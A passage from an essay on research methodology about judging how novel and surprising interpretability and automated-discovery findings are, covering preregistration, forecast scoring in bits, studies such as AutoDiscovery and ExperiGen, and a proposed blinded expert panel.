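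These repositories are still useful. A reader can compare the registered wording with the claims in the paper, look for predictions that the paper omits, and rerun the analysis on the published data. Li and Sreedhar had a second scoring program written from the registered text alone and required it to agree with the first on artificial results before reading the real ones. Anyone could repeat this check using their repository.

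None of these records would show whether someone had already run the experiment privately. A clinical trial has a clear starting point, because doctors can register it before treating the first patient. In interpretability, the models and SAEs are often public and experiments take little compute. One of Li and Sreedhar's training runs took about half an hour on a single graphics processor, and all 15 runs of their experiment on "a" and "an" took about six hours. Somebody could run such an experiment privately and register a prediction the next morning, and a registry wouldn't prevent that either. An author could also discard a failed run and register a slightly different study, or register several plans and release only the one that worked.

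Readers therefore depend on what authors choose to disclose. Chen reports running a pilot on 40 neurons before registering a comparison of Jev with GPT-4 on 400, and says the result holds without those 40. Before scoring any labels on a first set of clean passages, Chen also discarded that set because its peaks were unevenly spread. Such details make a record more believable, but a paper that omitted them would look tidier, and readers could not tell that anything was missing.

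### What failed predictions add

Reported failures are the best evidence that authors made their predictions before seeing the results. Suppose authors who predict blind are wrong 35% of the time, about the share of failures among Li and Sreedhar's scored predictions, while authors who have secretly seen their results register a wrong prediction 5% of the time. Blind authors are then seven times as likely to report a failure, and the others are about one and a half times as likely to report a success. One reported failure is therefore stronger evidence for blind prediction than five successes are against it.

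The failures have to concern something the authors cared about, since trivial ones could be included for show. Two of Zhu's three main expectations turned out to be false. Zhu also registered criteria for whether removing the interference between merged skills would repair merged models that had broken down, and the results met none of them. For each falsified prediction, Zhu reports how confident the author was beforehand, so readers can tell whether it had seemed nearly certain or only about as likely as not.

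Li and Sreedhar's wrong predictions about restoring the rule are good evidence that they had not tried the restoration beforehand, but weaker evidence about their other experiments. All three scored predictions for their first removal experiment passed, so there is less evidence that they had not tried that one beforehand. Nothing in the paper suggests that they had, and two of their five predictions about the second rule failed.

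A team can remove the doubt by making predictions about something that does not exist yet. The council team could register on 1 March and test its 40 properties on letters that arrive after 1 April. A team with a hypothesis about Gemma could publish its predictions for the next version before Google releases the weights.

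## Scoring how surprising a finding is

Authors who register their predictions record only what they expected. Outsiders can also assign probabilities to a result before it appears, and anyone can later use those probabilities to score how surprising it was. On 5 May 2024, Stephen Casper, the interpretability critic who later praised the chess study, published probabilities for ten predictions about Anthropic's next SAE paper. The paper came out later that month and described SAEs trained on Claude 3 Sonnet, then Anthropic's medium-sized commercial model.

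### Ten forecasts for one paper

| What the paper would contain | Casper's probability | Happened, in his judgement |
|---|---|---|
| People checking whether the texts that activate a feature look coherent | 99% | Yes |
| Changing the model's behaviour by turning hand-picked features up or down | 95% | Yes |
| A hand-picked demonstration of some useful type of task | 80% | Yes |
| Finding and fixing a harmful behaviour that was in the SAE's training data | 25% | No |
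| Fine-tuning a model through SAE features, and beating standard methods | 20% | No |
| Showing that a model loses unforeseen harmful abilities when its activations pass through an SAE | 20% | No |
| Detecting anomalies with an SAE, without examples to learn from | 15% | No |
| Training a model to withstand disturbances to its SAE features | 10% | No |
| Finding and fixing a new fault that was not in the SAE's training data | 5% | No |
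| Editing arbitrary behaviours instead of hand-picked ones | 5% | No |

Casper gave the paper 1 − *p* points for each thing it did and took away *p* points for each thing it did not do, where *p* was his probability. If $o_i$ is 1 for a forecast that came true and 0 for one that did not, the total is

$$\sum_{i=1}^{10}(o_i - p_i) = 3 - 3.74 = -0.74$$

The ten probabilities add up to 3.74, the number of accomplishments Casper expected, and the paper had three. A forecaster is calibrated if things they call 20% likely happen 20% of the time, and likewise for other probabilities. For a calibrated forecaster, each term averages zero over many papers, and so does the total. A negative total means the paper delivered less than the forecaster expected.

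The total does not measure how good the forecasts were. Casper's were good, since everything he put above 50% happened and nothing he put below 50% did. Someone who gave all ten items 30% would have forecast much worse, but their score for the paper would have been zero.

A shortfall of 0.74 is also small. If the ten events were independent, the total would typically land about one point above or below zero. Under Casper's probabilities, the paper's exact combination of successes and failures was the most likely one, with a 25% chance. The score's sign also depends on one judgement. A commenter asked whether the paper's experiments in changing the model's behaviour counted as a practical use. Casper replied that they could not count towards the item about fixing a harmful behaviour, because Anthropic had not compared them with other methods. If he had accepted them, the score would have been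 +0.26.

Later that year, Casper published eight new forecasts for the next SAE paper from Anthropic, Google DeepMind or OpenAI. A member of Google DeepMind's interpretability team objected that "the next paper" is a fragile condition, because it depends on how a team divides its work into publications. If his team got a good result on any one of the eight, it would probably publish that result alone. He thought the probabilities should therefore add up to well under 100%, and he recommended forecasting what would happen by a fixed date. Casper's added up to 165%. Casper replied that he expected the next paper to do 1.65 of the things on average, but he conceded that the objection had some merit and promised not to complain about a paper that did one thing really well, although his formula would still have given that paper −0.65.

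*Will at least 8 of Stephen Casper's 10 accomplishments for SAEs happen*, a question on the play-money prediction market Manifold, asked whether researchers anywhere would publicly achieve at least eight of the original ten by 26 May 2025, on a model about as good as Claude Sonnet. Three had already happened, so a "yes" required five of the other seven. An earlier copy of the question shows a 16% chance, which would mean about 45% for each of the seven if they were independent and equally likely. The question resolved to "no" in June 2025. Only 18 people traded on it, so the price is weak evidence of what the field expected. The "no" also does not show how many of the seven accomplishments researchers had achieved, which could be anywhere from none to four.

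### Surprise in bits

Casper's total depends only on the number of things a paper does. If Anthropic had achieved the three least likely items on the list and nothing else, the score would still have been −0.74. A measure of surprise has to give more weight to unlikely results. The usual one is

$$s = -\log_2 p$$

where $p$ is the probability that the forecaster gave to what turned out to be true. The unit is the bit, and each halving of the probability adds one. A true finding that forecasters had given 50% scores 1 bit, one they had given 5% scores 4.3, and one they had given 95% scores 0.07. The three things Anthropic's paper did score 0.4 bits together. The three least likely items would have scored 12.

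Surprise in bits measures how much a true finding should change the forecaster's mind, and the finding has to be true for the score to mean anything. Suppose forecasters give a claim 5%, and it then passes a test that detects real effects 80% of the time and passes 5% of false claims. The chance that the claim is true is now

$$\frac{0.05 \times 0.80}{0.05 \times 0.80 + 0.95 \times 0.05} \approx 46\%$$

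A claim that forecasters had given 50% would be 94% likely to be true after the same test. Ranking findings by surprise will therefore put many false ones at the top unless the test is strict. With the threshold of 0.00125 in the council team's registered plan and the same 80% detection rate, the unlikely claim would be 97% likely to be true.

The score also depends on whose probabilities go into it. If half of a panel gives a finding 90% and the other half gives it 1%, the average probability is 45.5%, which scores 1.1 bits. Averaging the panellists' scores instead gives 3.4 bits. The first method treats the panel as one forecaster, and the second gives the average surprise of its members. When a panel is this divided, either number is less useful than knowing that half of its members already expected the finding.

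### Forecasts from other researchers

Economists have tried to make such forecasts routine. In 2019, Stefano DellaVigna, Devin Pope and Eva Vivalt argued in the journal *Science* that researchers should collect predictions before their results are known. The predictions show how far a result departs from expectations, and they can help researchers choose which experiments to run. They can also make a null result easier to publish. If forecasters gave only a 10% chance that a treatment would do nothing, a null result scores 3.3 bits. The three economists helped set up the Social Science Prediction Platform, where research teams describe a study and other people forecast its results.

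An interpretability team could collect forecasts in the same way for an intervention it can describe in advance, such as suppressing a feature at a line break in a poem. This is harder for a discovery, because describing the study would reveal the finding. Forecasters asked "Do letters that mention a deadline get more replies?" can estimate the probability, but they have already received from the question the idea that the SAE is supposed to have contributed.

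### How far a language model changes its mind

Agarwal, Majumder and colleagues (2025), in *AutoDiscovery*, built a system that uses a language model's surprise to decide which hypotheses to explore. The system starts from a dataset with no research question. Language-model agents propose a hypothesis, write code to test it and analyse the output. Before the test, the system asks GPT-4o 30 times whether the hypothesis is true. Afterwards, it adds the test results to the prompt and asks another 30 times.

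If the model answers "true" $k$ times out of $n$ before the test and $m$ times after it, Agarwal and colleagues represent its belief by two Beta distributions, which are curves over the possible probabilities from 0 to 1:

$$\text{before: } \mathrm{Beta}(1+k,\ 1+n-k) \qquad \text{after: } \mathrm{Beta}(1+k+m,\ 1+2n-k-m)$$

The Bayesian surprise is the Kullback–Leibler divergence of the second curve from the first, a standard measure of how much one distribution differs from another. The system counts a finding as surprising only if the curve's average also crosses 50%. If the model answers "true" 6 times out of 30 before the test and 27 times after it, the average moves from 7/32 (22%) to 34/62 (55%), so the finding counts. The Bayesian surprise is about 10.9 bits. This can't be compared with the scores above because it measures the difference between two curves rather than the probability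 of one outcome.

Under this rule, an obviously more surprising finding can fail to count while a less surprising one counts. The second curve includes the answers from before the test, so a strong initial belief keeps the average close to where it started. A hypothesis that goes from 2 "true" answers to 27 ends with an average of 48% and does not count, while one that goes from 14 to 17 ends at 52% and does. The search uses only the yes-or-no verdict as its reward, so it learns to look for more findings like the second and learns nothing from the first.

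The search resembles AlphaZero's. It builds a tree of hypotheses, each suggested by the results above it, and divides its effort between branches that have produced surprises and branches it has hardly tried. Agarwal and colleagues tested it on 21 datasets from biology, economics, finance and the behavioural sciences, with 500 hypotheses for each. It found 5–29% more surprising results than four simpler strategies that used the same agents and definition of surprise, and did best on 17 of the 21 datasets. They also tried a program that runs simple statistical tests on up to a million subsets of the data in less than ten minutes, without a language model. This program produced 109 surprising results on average after GPT-4o judged its output and removed duplicates.

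A result with a high surprise score for GPT-4o may not surprise people, so Agarwal and colleagues compared the model's surprise with that of human raters. The raters, who had master's degrees or doctorates in scientific or technical fields, read hypotheses in sets of 20 and marked how far they believed each one on a scale from false to true. The questions did not include the results, so the answers record what the raters expected rather than what they judged in hindsight.

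| What the system searched for | Share of its findings that also surprised people |
|---|---|
| Bayesian surprise | 67% |
| Hypotheses the model called useful | 21% |
| Hypotheses the model called interesting | 15% |
| Hypotheses the model called surprising when asked directly | 11% |

Changes in the model's beliefs therefore predicted human surprise far better than its reports of being surprised. People rated the hypotheses from all four kinds of search about equally interesting and useful. Asking people what they believe seems more informative than asking what they find interesting.

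There are two reasons to be careful with the 67%. First, Agarwal and colleagues call the raters domain experts, but recruitment required only a degree in a broad technical field, and the raters spent about a minute on each hypothesis. Those who called themselves most familiar with a dataset and its subject agreed with the model about as often as the least familiar. Second, most of the surprises were hypotheses that the model thought plausible but the data didn't support. Such a result can be informative, but it can also mean that the dataset was too small to show the effect. It also differs from the usual discovery claim, which reports a pattern that somebody found.

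### Ratings after the results are in

In many evaluations of automated discovery, raters score novelty only after seeing the results. In *Hypothesis Hunting with Evolving Networks of Autonomous Scientific Agents*, Liu, Ruhrberg Estévez and colleagues (2025) had language-model agents analyse cancer data and review each other's work. The reviewing agents scored originality from 1 to 4 after reading the full report and its code.

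Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating Social Science Research via Agentic Hypothesization and Experimentation*, asked professors to rate novelty instead. Their system, ExperiGen, has one agent that proposes hypotheses and another that tests them and suggests refinements. One of its datasets comes from a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The professors rated 88% of 25 hypotheses as moderately or strongly novel.

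The 88% is 22 of 25 ratings, from five professors who each judged five hypotheses from a pool of ten. Sengupta and colleagues drew the ten at random from hypotheses they had already classed as novel. When they searched the literature for all of ExperiGen's significant findings, on every dataset, they found that about 40% had not appeared in earlier peer-reviewed work. The 88% therefore mostly shows that the professors agreed with the earlier classification, and it doesn't estimate how often ExperiGen finds something new.

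The professors also saw each hypothesis with its experimental design, effect sizes and robustness checks. One hypothesis was that appeals to evidence and personal experience are more persuasive when the original post makes claims tied to the writer's identity, for example about self-discipline. Under such posts, replies with these appeals succeeded 19.3% of the time, compared with 10.1% for other replies. Under the remaining posts, the difference was small. One professor commented, "I would not have predicted this pattern from prior literature." That may be true, but nobody had asked the professor for a prediction before showing the result. A reader could also have explained the opposite result by saying that people resist evidence that threatens their identity.

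The 88% could be too high or too low. Hindsight bias would lower novelty ratings, but a detailed hypothesis with a large effect and a careful analysis may seem more original than it is. If the professors had also rated some published findings and some hypotheses from a plain language model, presented in the same format, readers could see whether the professors gave high marks to everything.

Sengupta and colleagues report one strong test of whether a hypothesis was true. ExperiGen suggested that website forms get more sign-ups when they are centred and have a soft shadow, and a large consumer brand tested this design on randomly chosen visitors. The new page got 15,100 sign-ups, and the old page got 3,400. This is good evidence that the new design works better, but it does not show whether a web designer would have suggested it.

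### Checking novelty against later papers

*ShadowMiner v1* (Choi, 2026) checked the novelty of machine-generated hypotheses against papers published later. The program reads papers on artificial intelligence, records their claims as a network of linked concepts, and looks for missing links, which a language model turns into hypotheses. Choi restricted it to papers published before 1 January 2026, a cutoff just after the release of the model that wrote the hypotheses. It produced 103 hypotheses on nine topics. OpenAI's model o3 then judged whether papers from the following nine months or so took the same approach to the same problem, and found a match for 40 of the hypotheses.

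Before this check, a panel of three language models had labelled each hypothesis by comparing it with the three most similar earlier papers. Choi excluded eight hypotheses because of a date-handling error and three because their labels were unclear.

| Panel's label | Hypotheses | Matched a later paper |
|---|---|---|
| Already exists | 21 | 12 (57%) |
| New | 71 | 24 (34%) |

The hypotheses labelled as new were less likely to appear in later work, although the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.054). Choi suggests, but has not tested, that a hypothesis close to existing papers belongs to an active research area, where someone is likely to publish something similar soon.

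When a later paper matches a discovery tool's hypothesis, the idea was sensible enough for other researchers to pursue. But they reached it without the tool, so the tool could have brought it forward by nine months at most. Hypotheses that matched nothing may be original, useless, or in a paper that the search missed. The best candidates for counterfactual credit are hypotheses that nobody else reached in the window and that a later experiment confirms, and a freeze date alone is not enough to identify them.

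The labels and the matches are also unreliable. o3 relabelled the hypotheses and agreed with the panel on only 2 of the 26 that the panel had labelled as existing. Another OpenAI model, gpt-5, rechecked the 40 matches and rejected 22, which would reduce the share that appeared from 39% to 17%. No person has checked either set. One model on the panel was released in April 2026 and may have been trained on papers from after the freeze date. It could have labelled a hypothesis as existing because the later paper was in its training data, which would be a form of hindsight bias.

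### A blinded panel for the council letters

The council team can avoid most of these problems by asking people for their expectations at the right moment. The panel can work once the team has closed its registered list of 40 claims, half from the SAE and half from a plain language model, and before the archivist releases the reply records:

1. Someone outside the team rewrites all 40 claims in the same plain style and shuffles them. Without this step, panellists might guess the source, since SAE findings tend to be narrower than a language model's.
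2. That person makes two questionnaires. Each claim appears as the team found it in one and reversed in the other, and each questionnaire contains 20 reversed claims.
3. Ten people who have worked in council offices each fill in one questionnaire, five people for each version. They give the probability that each statement is true, assuming that the two groups of letters differ at all.
4. The archivist releases the records, and the team scores the claims that pass the test.

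If the panellists who saw a claim as found give it an average probability $a$, and those who saw the reversed version give that version $r$, the panel's probability for the true direction is

$$p = \frac{a + (1 - r)}{2}$$

The table shows four claims that passed, with invented answers.

| Letters that… | Found by | Belief in the claim as found | Belief in the reversed claim | Probability of the true direction | Surprise |
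|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| mention a deadline get more replies | SAE | 80% | 70% | 55% | 0.86 bits |
| quote a case number from an earlier reply get more replies | SAE | 90% | 10% | 90% | 0.15 bits |
| name a particular councillor get fewer replies | SAE | 25% | 85% | 20% | 2.32 bits |
| are polite get more replies | Language model | 75% | 35% | 70% | 0.51 bits |

The deadline claim shows why the reversed versions matter. A panel that had seen only the original would have given it 80%, and a critic could have called it obvious. But the half of the panel that saw the reversed version thought it 70% likely that deadlines lead to *fewer* replies. The panel as a whole found both versions plausible and had almost no idea which was right. For a choice between two directions, a score of 1 bit means that the panel favoured neither, and a higher score means that it leaned the wrong way.

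The language model's claims provide a comparison that ExperiGen's professors lacked. Suppose 12 of the SAE's 20 claims pass, with an average surprise of 1.4 bits, and 14 of the language model's pass, with an average of 0.5 bits. The language model would have found slightly more true patterns, but the SAE would have found more that council staff did not expect. If both averages were about 0.5 bits, the team could not claim that the SAE was better at finding surprising patterns.

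A panel of ten gives only a rough score for a single claim. If panellists' answers typically differ from the average by 25 percentage points, the panel average is uncertain by about 15 points either way, and the deadline claim could score anywhere from 0.5 to 1.3 bits. Averages over a dozen claims are more reliable, though a panel that shares a misconception will be wrong about several claims at once. At the pace and pay of the raters in the AutoDiscovery study, having ten people judge 40 claims would take under seven hours in total and cost about $110, though experienced council staff would probably charge more.

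### Believing a claim and thinking of it

The panel's main limitation is that its members only judge claims others have proposed. Council staff may readily believe that letters quoting a case number get more replies, since such letters are easier to file, even if none of them would have thought of it themselves. The panel's 90% measures how plausible the claim is once stated. The grandmasters faced a harder test because they had to find AlphaZero's move without seeing it.

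A second group therefore has to generate hypotheses without seeing the team's list. For example, 20 other council staff could each spend an afternoon listing 20 properties that might affect whether a letter gets a reply.

| Letters that… | Panel's probability of the true direction | Staff who listed the property |
|---|---|---|
| mention a deadline | 55% | 3 of 20 |
| quote a case number | 90% | 1 of 20 |
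| name a particular councillor | 20% | 4 of 20, all expecting more replies |
| are polite | 70% | 16 of 20 |

The panel judged the case-number finding the most obvious of the four, at 0.15 bits, but only 5% of the second group thought of it, which is 4.3 bits. The finding is easy to believe, but few people would have come up with it. The councillor finding has the opposite pattern. Several people thought of the property but expected the wrong effect, much as the headline researchers thought of fear words but wrongly predicted that they would raise clicks. For the councillor finding, the team needed the data more than it needed the SAE to suggest what to look at.

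When nobody in the second group lists a property, the formula gives an infinite score. A common correction adds one imaginary person who listed it and one who did not, so 0 of 20 becomes 1 of 22, or 4.5 bits. Agarwal and colleagues' Beta curves include the same correction. A result of 0 out of 20 is compatible with a true rate of up to about 14%, so a small group cannot show whether nobody would have an idea or one person in ten would.

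An idea that few individuals would have may still be likely to occur to someone in the field. If each person has a 5% chance of thinking of the case number, the chance that at least one person does is 19% in a team of four and 92% in a group of 50. These chances are lower if everyone reads the same papers.

Someone also has to judge whether a proposal matches a finding, and the disagreement between o3 and gpt-5 shows how much that judgment can matter. If a staff member writes "letters that show the sender has been in touch before", the judge has to decide whether that counts as the case-number finding. Two people should judge the matches separately, without knowing which lists came from the staff, and the team should report how often they agreed.

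If few experts are available, the same people can do both tasks, as long as they write their own lists before they see the team's. Otherwise, they would get ideas from the questionnaire. Language models can also act as extra proposers if their training ended before anyone announced the finding. Karvonen and colleagues used models as proposers, asking for five guesses at a time.

Even the second group's answers measure surprise, not credit. Its members worked from memory for an afternoon, whereas people reading the letters might notice the case numbers by the second day. Credit still depends on the baseline arm. If the language model also lists case numbers, the SAE deserves little credit for finding them, even though only one of the 20 staff had thought of them.
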